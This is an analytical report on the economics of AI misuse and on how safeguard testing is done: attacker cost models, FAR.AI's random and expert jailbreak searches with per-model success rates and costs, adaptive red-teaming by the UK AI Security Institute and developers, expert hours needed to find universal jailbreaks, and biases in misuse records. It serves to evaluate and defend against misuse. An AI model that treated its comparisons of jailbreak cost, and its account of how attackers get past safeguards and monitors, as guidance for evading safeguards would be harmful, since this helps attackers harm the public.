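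Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software, with up to three years of attacks on each. Attackers mostly used one exploit for each version of a program and preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, they used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. One pair of exploits for the same version of Internet Explorer seemed to contradict the model, but the code for the second was almost a copy of the first, so it took almost no effort to write. The results for server software were less clear.

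The data are from 2013 or earlier, and the model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks reached. Another possible reason attackers reuse exploits is that very few people can write them. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets. Either way, most mass attackers take their exploits from a shared pool.

If people who misuse AI behave similarly, most of them will copy a published jailbreak and use it until it stops working. That may happen quickly on a hosted model, because the developer can change the safeguards for everyone at once, whereas software users can take more than six months to fix 90% of vulnerable systems. A jailbreak for an open-weight model can keep working indefinitely.

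### Substitutes for a well-protected model

An attacker who finds one model too expensive to jailbreak can use a provider with weaker safeguards, an open-weight model, an existing criminal tool or a hired person. A safeguard therefore raises the attacker's costs only up to the price of the next best option. Suppose an attacker will pay up to $100 for a result. The jailbreak costs $300, but an open-weight model gives an equally good result for $40, so the attacker uses that. Raising the price of the jailbreak to $3,000 would make no difference. If the open-weight model cost $150 to set up and run, the attacker would give up.

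A safeguard has some effect when the next best tool is worse, as it often is. Suppose a criminal could earn $1,000 with help from the protected model but only $600 with an open-weight model that costs $40. The open-weight model would yield a profit of $560, so the criminal prefers the protected model as long as a jailbreak costs less than $440. With a $300 jailbreak the criminal makes $700, but if a stronger safeguard raises the price to $600, the criminal switches to the open-weight model and makes $560. The increase takes away $140 of profit, and strengthening the safeguard further would take away nothing more. It may prevent more than $140 of harm if the weaker tool reaches fewer victims or does less damage to each.

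Strong safeguards are most useful on a model that is well ahead of every alternative, and they become less useful when someone releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Fable 5's safeguards could do little good in the Amazon case because weaker models could write the same code.

Safeguards still matter even though attackers almost always have another tool available. If every developer of a hosted model used the other models as an excuse for weak safeguards, attackers could choose among the best ones. Substitutes also take time to find and some skill to run. Someone who wants a result worth $20 and has never installed a model may well stop at the first refusal, even though a free alternative exists.

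### How AI changes the costs

AI can reduce the cost per target, which used to limit careful attacks to a few valuable victims. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers have had to choose between attacking millions of people in the same way and working hard on one valuable target. They expect language models to let attackers do both. Their formula for the value of an attack is the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. This is almost the same as the model above, but with the cost per target already subtracted from the profit.

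Carlini and colleagues gave a language model half a million emails from employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool. The search cost roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Carlini and colleagues calculated that using the AI was more profitable if a password was worth more than 40 cents. A stronger model read everything that each of 150 employees had sent or received and worked out that one of them was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. Running that model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least tens of dollars per employee. Few criminals would pay that much without knowing which employees they could blackmail.

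They also looked for flaws in software that is normally too obscure to be worth attacking. The model examined 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for a total of $270. It reported 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. That is $90 for each serious flaw, not counting the time people spent checking the reports. An attacker would have to make 9 cents from each of 1,000 users to recover the $90. Carlini and colleagues thought such attacks were probably not profitable yet, but would become so as models got cheaper. In the password test, a newer model had outperformed the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of its launch price.

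Attackers can tolerate model errors in this kind of attack. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. A company using the same model to run payroll could not accept that error rate.

Cheaper AI makes little difference if it saves money on something that was already cheap. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that reports of phishing to the FBI did not rise notably in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing attacks fell sharply after a company stopped giving away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, although they acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI. They also suggest that tests of how convincingly a model writes may measure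 the wrong skill if scammers want implausible emails that only the most gullible will answer.

AI could change that preference as well. If a scammer nets $2,000 from each person who pays and spends $20 worth of time on each failed correspondence, about 1% of the people who reply have to pay for the scam to break even. If an AI system handles each correspondence for 20 cents, only about 0.01% have to pay. The scammer then has much less reason to discourage doubtful readers and might do better with a convincing email. So testing how fluently an AI system writes may matter more once AI can also handle the replies.

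### How many software flaws attackers use

Records of software flaws give a rough idea of whether attackers use everything available to them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November. A separate count for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Yet the share that attackers exploited remained near 1.4%.

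In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly confirmed as exploited rose 10% from the previous six months, to 495, while the number of published flaws rose 45%, according to VulnCheck figures in Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). The ratio of newly exploited to published flaws peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% for the first half of 2025. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

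This is roughly what the profit model predicts. A criminal who already has a working exploit gains little from another thousand published flaws, especially if they affect software that few people use. But if the exploited share stays steady as the total grows, the number of exploited flaws still rises. For example, 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400. Attackers have also become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

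The ratio is not very reliable. Attackers often begin to exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so Garrity says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks exploitation, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which increases the number published without any change in attacks. Attacks on obscure software, which Carlini and colleagues expect AI to make profitable, may also go unnoticed.

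A recent case only partly fits the work-averse model. In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks on VulnCheck's decoy systems in 23 days, from 12 internet addresses. The attacks used only eight flaws. The attackers were selective, as Allodi and colleagues would expect, but they did not wait for an old exploit to lose its effectiveness. They started using five of the flaws within 24 hours of registration. This speed suggests that a new exploit took little initial effort, although Baines's figures do not show whether AI was the reason.

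### Attackers who are not after money

The profit model doesn't apply to attackers who aren't trying to make money. Carlini and colleagues exclude attackers who act out of curiosity or ideology, who want to disrupt a service or steal trade secrets, or who work for national security. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), based on workshops with 43 experts on online harms, describes a profit motive for scams and an ideological one for violent extremism. Sexual images of a classmate may have no value to anyone except the pupil who wants them.

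Attackers who want something other than money often care about one particular target. A thief who finds one account too well protected can rob someone else, but a stalker wants a specific person, and a state's hackers may have orders to enter a specific network. Herley describes attackers who spent several hours getting into a journalist's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping his devices. The attack would have been a poor way to earn a living, but getting in may be enough for people who want attention or revenge.

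These attackers are limited by what they can afford. Suppose an extremist has $1,000, a jailbreak costs $300 and each attempt at a harmful task costs $7. After buying the jailbreak, the extremist can make 100 attempts. If each has a 2% chance of success, as in the earlier example of the pupils, at least one will probably succeed. Now suppose a success would earn a criminal $100. Each attempt would earn $2 on average but cost $7, so the criminal would not start. A developer who assumed that every attacker was motivated by profit would wrongly conclude that the safeguards were strong enough.

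A tester may charge hundreds of dollars for a week's work on a jailbreak, while someone with a grievance does the same work in the evenings and counts it as free. For people like this, a dollar price overstates how much protection the safeguard gives. The hours and skill required and the chance of a ban are better measures.

But not everyone without a financial motive is determined. Many people who want a fake nude image would pay $5 for one but would not spend a weekend learning to run an open-weight model. A small increase in cost or effort may be enough to deter them, as it was for the user who valued a result at $20. Others with the same sexual motive will spend months collecting and making such images, so a tester cannot tell from the motive alone how much persistence to assume.

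State attackers can spend far more on an attack than it earns. Carlini and colleagues thought that the models of early 2025 would help them little, because states already had the resources they needed and models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The second reason has since weakened. By mid-2026, AI had helped researchers find flaws in Windows and Linux that attackers later exploited.

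## What naive and adaptive tests measure

Testers can spend anything from a few seconds to thousands of hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and each level of effort simulates a different attacker.

| Test | What the tester does | Attacker it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Asks for the harmful help directly, once or several times | Casual user |
| Known trick | Copies a published jailbreak | Casual user who has looked for advice online |
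| Automated search over known tricks | Runs software that tries many combinations of published tricks | Someone with a tool and a little money but no particular skill |
| Expert composition | Chooses combinations from experience with other models | Skilled jailbreaker who has not studied this model |
| Adaptive search | Changes the attack after each response, by hand or with software | Determined attacker |

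Of these, only adaptive search is an adaptive test. Expert composition takes skill but counts as naive because the specialist writes every attempt before seeing how the model responds.

If a test attack succeeds, any more skilled attacker could succeed too, since an expert can also type a plain request. A failed attack is evidence of safety only against attackers who try no harder than the tester did.

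### FAR.AI's test of four models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared how well four companies' leading models withstood combinations of known tricks. They ran the comparison for FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, in two separate weeks around the start and middle of July 2026.

They assembled 67 building blocks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine in more than 100 million ways, so software drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced tester put together another 500, leaving out blocks that seldom help.

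The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions about information that is itself dangerous, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. Trying every combination on every request was impractical, so each combination was first tried on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tried on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, it was tried on all 72. A combination that then succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests counted as a universal jailbreak.

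| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert had half as many attempts, so the counts alone understate the expert's advantage. On Grok 4.5, the count rose about sixfold and the success rate twelvefold; on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose about 13-fold and the success rate 26-fold. At these rates, someone who picked combinations at random would need to try an average of 16 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while someone who chose as well as the expert would need to try about one or two.

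The dollar figures cover only the price of using the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out working hours and the cost of replacing banned accounts. They also depend on how carefully the attacker spends. Finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for a single domain cost between $102 and $206, except in biology, where random search found none. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round and fully tested every combination would have paid between $719 and $954. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

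Some combination of tricks may still work as a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even though testing found none. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that would work could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For the expert's 500 combinations, the limit is 0.6%. Timm and colleagues convert the random result into a minimum cost of $14,200 per domain. But they give the same figure for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, so it cannot be used to tell which of the two models is stronger. It also applies only to an attacker who keeps drawing from the same collection of tricks.

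The published counts of successful jailbreaks may be somewhat low. Automated graders judged the responses, and when people checked 600 of them, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures. Neither the graders nor the people checked whether the answers were accurate, so the counts do not measure uplift.

### What cheap tests get right

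Random search was good at finding where a model was weakest. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of random and expert combinations across ten model-domain pairs, using the two models that had failed. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the pairs identically. A developer could therefore use a cheap automated search to decide which domain to fix first, but the results would be badly misleading as a measure of how weak that domain was.

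The agreement is limited evidence because both sets of combinations came from the same 67 building blocks, so the expert could not expose a weakness that the collection didn't cover. Ten pairs from two models is also a small sample.

Results by domain are still useful because companies often strengthen one domain at a time. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did the same or worse. A single score for the whole model would have hidden the improvement in biology.

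Plain requests were much less informative than random search. Timm and colleagues sent all 360 requests ten times each without a jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any attempt worked. Grok 4.5 answered 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. By this measure Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe, although the expert found 231 universal jailbreaks for one and none for the other.

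Plain requests were also a poor guide to Grok 4.5's weak points. The model answered none of the 72 plain chemistry requests and one plain biology request, but chemistry was the easiest domain to jailbreak and biology was the one where the model resisted jailbreaking.

The wording of the requests also affected whether the models answered. All 17 answers were to technical questions, and no model answered any of the 180 requests that stated a harmful purpose. A test that used only openly harmful requests would have given all four models a perfect score.

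Plain requests can be used to rank models when the models still answer a fair share of them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on fifty difficult multiple-choice questions about harmful biology. It asked each question directly and then tried six methods of attack, with up to twelve calls to the model per question. Ranking the models by their plain results gives almost the same order as ranking them by the most successful attack on each (the rank correlation is again about 0.93).

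The size of the increase varied widely between models, however. Correct answers rose from 1.3% to 50.6% for GPT-5, a factor of 39, but only from 77.7% to 86.1% for o3-mini, a factor of 1.1, so no single multiplier can convert a naive result into an estimate of an adaptive one. The models with the best naive results also had the most room to get worse. By July 2026, three of the four leading models in FAR.AI's test answered at most one plain request in 360, so their naive results give almost no basis for ranking them.

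### What adaptive search adds

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive search because running it across so many requests and combinations would have cost too much. They note that it can be particularly effective against the most robust models, on which fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The study therefore lacks the most important kind of test for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its results don't set an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve with either model.

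The UK AI Security Institute did use adaptive search on GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's system card, a safety document published with the model, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks got the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. FAR.AI had found nothing in the same domain after trying 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.6 Sol.

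The two results are not directly comparable. Unlike real attackers, the institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and could see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. OpenAI had also worked to fix the reported jailbreaks by launch, and FAR.AI tested the released model, so those fixes may explain some of the difference. But the institute expected that further testing would find similar jailbreaks.

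Research on Anthropic's models supports the same conclusion. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks. Almost all the fixed attacks failed, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, but an attacker doesn't need a universal jailbreak to get one particular answer.

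OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several levels of effort against a single model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI first retried cyber jailbreaks reported for earlier models. It also tried systematic variations on established attacks. Neither approach produced a working exploit on its benchmark. Its staff then searched for new methods, often with access to the model's private reasoning, and found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them. If it had tested only the old jailbreaks and variations on established attacks, it would have found no successful attack.

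Adaptive tests can give conflicting results as well. Four private firms also tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, with less inside information than OpenAI's own staff had, and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria. To interpret an adaptive result, readers therefore need to know what the testers could see and how long they had. OpenAI reports its automated multi-message tests by number of attempts, and the model passes at a given number only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is more useful than a single rate because readers can pick the number of attempts that a particular attacker could make.

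### How fixed tests age

A fixed set of attacks measures resistance to those attacks, and its difficulty depends on which models the attacks were meant to beat. OpenAI built one such set by having attack programs write prompts to jailbreak its GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. On the cyber prompts, Sol refused 59.0% and Astra refused 91.5%.

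The 5.8% and FAR.AI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks can both be true, because the tests differed. OpenAI chose prompts meant to defeat earlier models and tested the models without the filters and monitors that protect them in actual use, so its figure describes only one layer of defence. FAR.AI tested the whole system, using attacks that nobody had tailored to the model.

Half of the prompts behind the 97.3% figure came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in training, which reduces the risk that GPT-6 Astra had learned to recognise the test. However, the figure does not estimate how the model would fare against someone who wrote new prompts specifically for it.

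Success rates after a repair are the easiest to misread, because they may cover only the attack that was repaired. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best one it found, the model completed 10.0% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark while all safeguards were on, and 0% after OpenAI added protections. That 0% is good evidence that OpenAI stopped this attack, but the UK institute still expected to find others.

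### How many hours an expert needs

Once an attacker has a good universal jailbreak, the attack success rate may be close to 100%, so the model's main protection is the time it takes to find one. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks obtain answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The hours spent finding a jailbreak are therefore often a better measure than the success rate of how well a model resists a determined attacker.

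In the spring of 2026, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including those that took several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final fix.

| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Source |
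|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart | Biological | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Later of the two models | Biological | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| One model, 2025 | Biological | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, with privileged access | OpenAI |

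The institute offers two reasons for the differences between domains. Some companies add monitors for only one category of misuse, which leaves other categories easier to attack. Requests with few legitimate uses, such as some about biological weapons, are also easier to block without turning away ordinary users. More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. Across the models in one public competition, general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack.

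These hours do not translate directly into hours for other attackers. A state, for example, could assign many experts at once. OpenAI says its outside testers have built up techniques over many releases, so a short time may partly reflect their experience. The table has no separate figures for fraud or sexual images, which would presumably fall under other harmful content.

Automation can replace some of the expert's time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Anyone with such software could spend money on computing instead of hours on trial and error. A test in which people worked by hand would overstate how long the safeguards would delay that person.

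For the best-defended models, there may be no jailbreak time to report. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, which might be enough for someone who only wants help with a common crime.

### How an expert's jailbreak reaches casual users

An expert can publish a universal jailbreak, sell it or build it into a tool. Anyone who copies it gets close to the expert's success rate until the developer patches it. FAR.AI's average cost of finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro was $278, which would be about 28 cents per customer for the seller with 1,000 customers in the earlier example.

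Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the highest discoverability score to a technique that is already public or very easy to find. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even though the model hasn't changed. A separate score covers how much skill a person needs to use the technique once they have it.

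Exact copies of public tricks probably stop working fairly quickly on hosted models. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the tricks they collected because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated versions. The underlying methods often still worked in a new form. A casual user who pastes an old prompt will therefore probably do worse than one whose tool writes a new version each time.

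Public claims of a jailbreak are weak evidence that casual users have gained much. Within days of Fable 5's release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got past its safeguards, according to HEAL Security. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic responded to a publicised jailbreak of the model by saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. But Anthropic was checking its own product, and its review could have missed misuse that its monitors did not recognise.

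None of these tests measured how many ordinary users copy a shared jailbreak or how long a typical one lasts, and both can greatly affect how much misuse succeeds. In the earlier example, 1,000 pupils asked plainly and got 20 pictures between them. If 100 of them instead use a shared jailbreak that works 60% of the time, those 100 get 60 pictures and the other 900 get 18, for a total of 78. If the requests are spread evenly over 30 days and the developer patches the jailbreak after three, the total falls to about 26.

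A developer of a hosted model could estimate both numbers by searching its own records for known jailbreaks and noting when each one stops working. Until it does, it should not assume that the plain-request result describes its casual users. Developers can't patch the copies of an open-weight model that people already have, so testers should expect a published jailbreak to remain available to anyone who can follow the instructions.

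## What misuse records show and what they miss

Tests of safeguards show what an attacker with a given amount of skill and time can get from a model, but not how many such attackers there are or which harms they cause. Testers need records of real misuse to learn that, but every kind of record captures some attackers much more readily than others.

### How a company makes a threat intelligence report

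Companies and agencies publish threat intelligence reports describing attackers they have detected and what those attackers did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means covertly copying a model's abilities into a competing one.

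A case may begin when a classifier blocks a request, such as one for help with a grant application for research on enhancing a mosquito-borne virus. Other cases begin with an internal investigation or a tip. Outsiders tipped off Anthropic about two of the nine influence operations it describes, and one of those tips came from OpenAI.

Investigators then look for related accounts and try to identify who runs them, comparing account data, internet infrastructure and public sources with what the users wrote. Some users reveal who they are. Staff of Iranian propaganda institutions, for example, disguised their location but repeatedly named their employers in conversation. Anthropic has high confidence in some attributions and low confidence in others, and sometimes it cannot name anyone.

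Anthropic bans the accounts involved, adjusts its detection systems and often shares what it learns with authorities and other companies. A ban may not last; one operator regained access within days. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and it says these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found.

This choice makes the report a poor guide to how common each harm is. The PDF version has about 37 pages on cyber operations, 40 on influence operations and only four on scams and fraud, but that doesn't mean influence operations are ten times as common as fraud. The seven areas don't include fake nude images of classmates, but Claude could not generate images, so a company that runs an image generator would have very different records.

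Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The stronger safeguards on those models may have stopped attackers or sent them to easier targets. But any misuse that got past the monitors would also be missing from the report.

A developer may also know exactly what help an attacker received without knowing how much harm followed, because it sees only part of each operation. Anthropic can see someone plan a fake news campaign and write the articles, but it can't follow the campaign once it goes live. It relies on public sources and data from other companies to judge how many people the articles reached.

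### What outsiders can check

Critics complain that nobody outside the company can check these accounts. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who objected that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking meaningful questions.

Security specialists had made similar complaints about Anthropic's November 2025 report on a largely automated espionage campaign. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, a critic named Tentler wanted logs that would verify the campaign. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise thought the report mostly repackaged trends specialists had known about for years.

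Outsiders can't easily tell from an attack whether the attacker used a language model. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* explains that no single piece of data proves it. Analysts have to combine weaker clues, such as nonsensical decisions, the speed of a campaign and the variety of its attacks.

The critics are right that outsiders lack the most important evidence, the conversations with Claude. Without them, outsiders cannot check how much the model contributed or whether Anthropic read the users' intentions correctly. They can check some other details, because the September report lists internet addresses, websites and fake accounts. Journalists had also described one of the surveillance companies in 2023, three years before Anthropic banned its account. Outsiders therefore have more reason to believe that the operations took place than to believe any estimate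 of how much AI helped them.

Anthropic also decides what counts as misuse. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the computer scientist John Thickstun says that AI companies are in an uncomfortable position when they make such value judgements without democratic oversight. The judgement is difficult in the biological cases, where the people involved were working scientists who got around Anthropic's access rules, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. A tester would not have enough evidence to count them all as would-be poisoners.

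### Incident databases, police records and surveys

Other records start from the harm instead of the attacker's account, so they include people who use any company's model or none.

| Record | What creates an entry | Attackers it tends to capture | Attackers it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence report | A company detects and investigates an account | Persistent users of that company's products | Users of other models; people who ask once and give up |
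| Incident database | Journalists cover a case and somebody submits it | People with famous victims, large gains or unusual methods | People who commit common offences against private individuals |
| Police or hotline record | A victim complains or a platform detects illegal material | People whom victims can identify; people who share known images | Anonymous attackers; people whose victims stay silent |
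| Victim survey | A researcher questions a sample of people | People with many victims, including victims who never went to the police | People who cause rare harms; people whose victims never notice |

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that volunteers help maintain. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts its size at 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. Counting reports instead of incidents therefore gives extra weight to the incidents that journalists covered most.

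Even a careful count of incidents provides little information about the attackers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that in 9.4% of the database's incidents, neither the AI system's developer nor the person or organisation using it was known. About 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people.

Misuse records also lack a total to compare the incidents with. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed 296 deepfake incidents, but nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. As a substitute for that count, the study used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their popularity may indicate whether interest in the technology is growing, but not what share of its users do harm.

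News coverage can mislead researchers about which attackers matter. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake. Video of public figures was the subject of 71% of them, and only one paper dealt with sexual images made by victims' peers. Raza argues that a fake video of a politician gets far more attention than any single case of school bullying or telephone fraud, although together such cases do much more harm. The data mix counts of complaints, videos and victims, so they can't be used to rank the harms precisely, but they do support Raza's point that researchers neglected some common ones.

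Police records show more about who the offenders are than company reports or news databases, which would not reliably include ages. In the South Korean school deepfake cases of 2024, over 80% of the suspects whom police identified were minors, according to Raza. But a victim can name a classmate more easily than a stranger, so minors may make up a smaller share of all offenders than of identified suspects.

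Hotline figures usually count files or reports, not people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. One person with a video generator could make thousands, so the 260-fold increase does not mean 260 times as many offenders. In a more extreme case described by Kelley and colleagues, a single viral meme led to a million reports in one day in 2023 to the main American clearinghouse for such material.

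Platforms find much of this material by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of images that investigators have already seen. This method catches people who share old images but can miss people who generate new ones.

For fraud to be recorded, victims have to notice it and be willing to report it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that embarrassment and fear of further harm discourage individuals and institutions from reporting. Victims who do report may not know whether the voice on the phone was cloned. Raza notes that some voice-clone fraud is also counted as business email fraud.

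Surveys reach victims who never complained to anyone. For example, Kelley and colleagues cite a finding that about 48% of people worldwide report experiencing online hate or harassment. That figure includes harassment without AI, and it cannot show how many harassers there are, because one person who harasses a thousand victims would produce the same survey result as a thousand people who each harass a different victim.

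### How much skill the reported cases took

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to describe the attackers. It covers 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024, found through manual searches and software that monitors social media and news sites. Most required little technical skill. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited the AI systems' ordinary capabilities rather than attacking the systems themselves. All four jailbreaks in the data were research demonstrations.

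The jailbreak figure is weak evidence because journalists seldom hear about someone who quietly gets past a safeguard. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the press favours sensational cases. They counted 249 uses of a tactic, of which 66 aimed to sway public opinion, 45 to defraud people and only three to carry out cyberattacks. Cyberattacks were probably more common than that, because hidden intrusions seldom reach the press.

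Low technical skill also doesn't mean low effort. In one fraud case, criminals impersonated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and obtained $25 million. The software may have been easy to use, but the criminals had to choose a target, learn who the colleagues were and arrange the call. A naive test would not represent such determined attackers well.

Later collections of news reports are larger but do not establish how skilled the attackers were. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents and found that malicious use was a common cause and that most incidents harmed someone other than the person using the AI. They recorded the type of output, the victims, the harm and its cause, but not the user's skill. They also caution that their data probably do not reflect how often each harm occurs.

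*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that malicious use rose sharply from the early 2020s and faster still from 2023 to 2025. The study links this rise to the growing visibility of sexual deepfakes, grooming and impersonation, so some of it may come from increased reporting. The finding that attackers need little skill still seems to hold for fake images and voices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many of the tools as cheap or free, anonymous and usable without technical expertise.

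The picture has changed more for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account used AI for 16 different attack techniques, a range that might have indicated a well-resourced group five years earlier. Claude rated each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and tools, and this rating had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. By September, Anthropic was reporting that individuals could run campaigns that had required teams of skilled operators a year before. Records that show mostly unskilled attackers are therefore less reassuring than they were in 2024.

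### Correcting for who gets caught

Careless attackers are easier to catch, so a company's misuse records could overrepresent them. Anthropic thinks people who openly state malicious intent are often not very sophisticated, because more capable attackers make their requests look legitimate.

Suppose 1,000 casual and 100 expert attackers misuse a model. The company catches half of the casual attackers but only one in twenty of the experts. Its records then contain 500 casual attackers and five experts, so experts make up about 1% of recorded attackers but 9% of all attackers.

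If the company knows these detection rates, it can estimate the true numbers by dividing the attackers it caught by the share it catches. That gives 500 ÷ 0.5 = 1,000 casual attackers and 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 experts. But the estimate for experts is less reliable. If the company wrongly believed it caught one expert in ten, it would estimate 50 experts, and if it believed one in fifty, 250. Even with the right rate, chance has a large effect on so small a count, and five detections are compatible with anything from about 30 to 230 experts.

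A company could estimate its detection rates by having testers pose as attackers and counting how many its investigators notice. It could also check how many of the operations reported by outsiders it had already found. If it had found 12 of 20, its detection rate for operations that outsiders can detect would be about 60%. Its rate for those that outsiders miss would probably be lower.

Someone who sees the full list of bans will think experts barely exist, but publishing only notable cases can make experts seem far more common than they are. Suppose the company publishes ten case studies, covering all five experts and the five most striking casual attackers. Experts would then make up half of the published cases.

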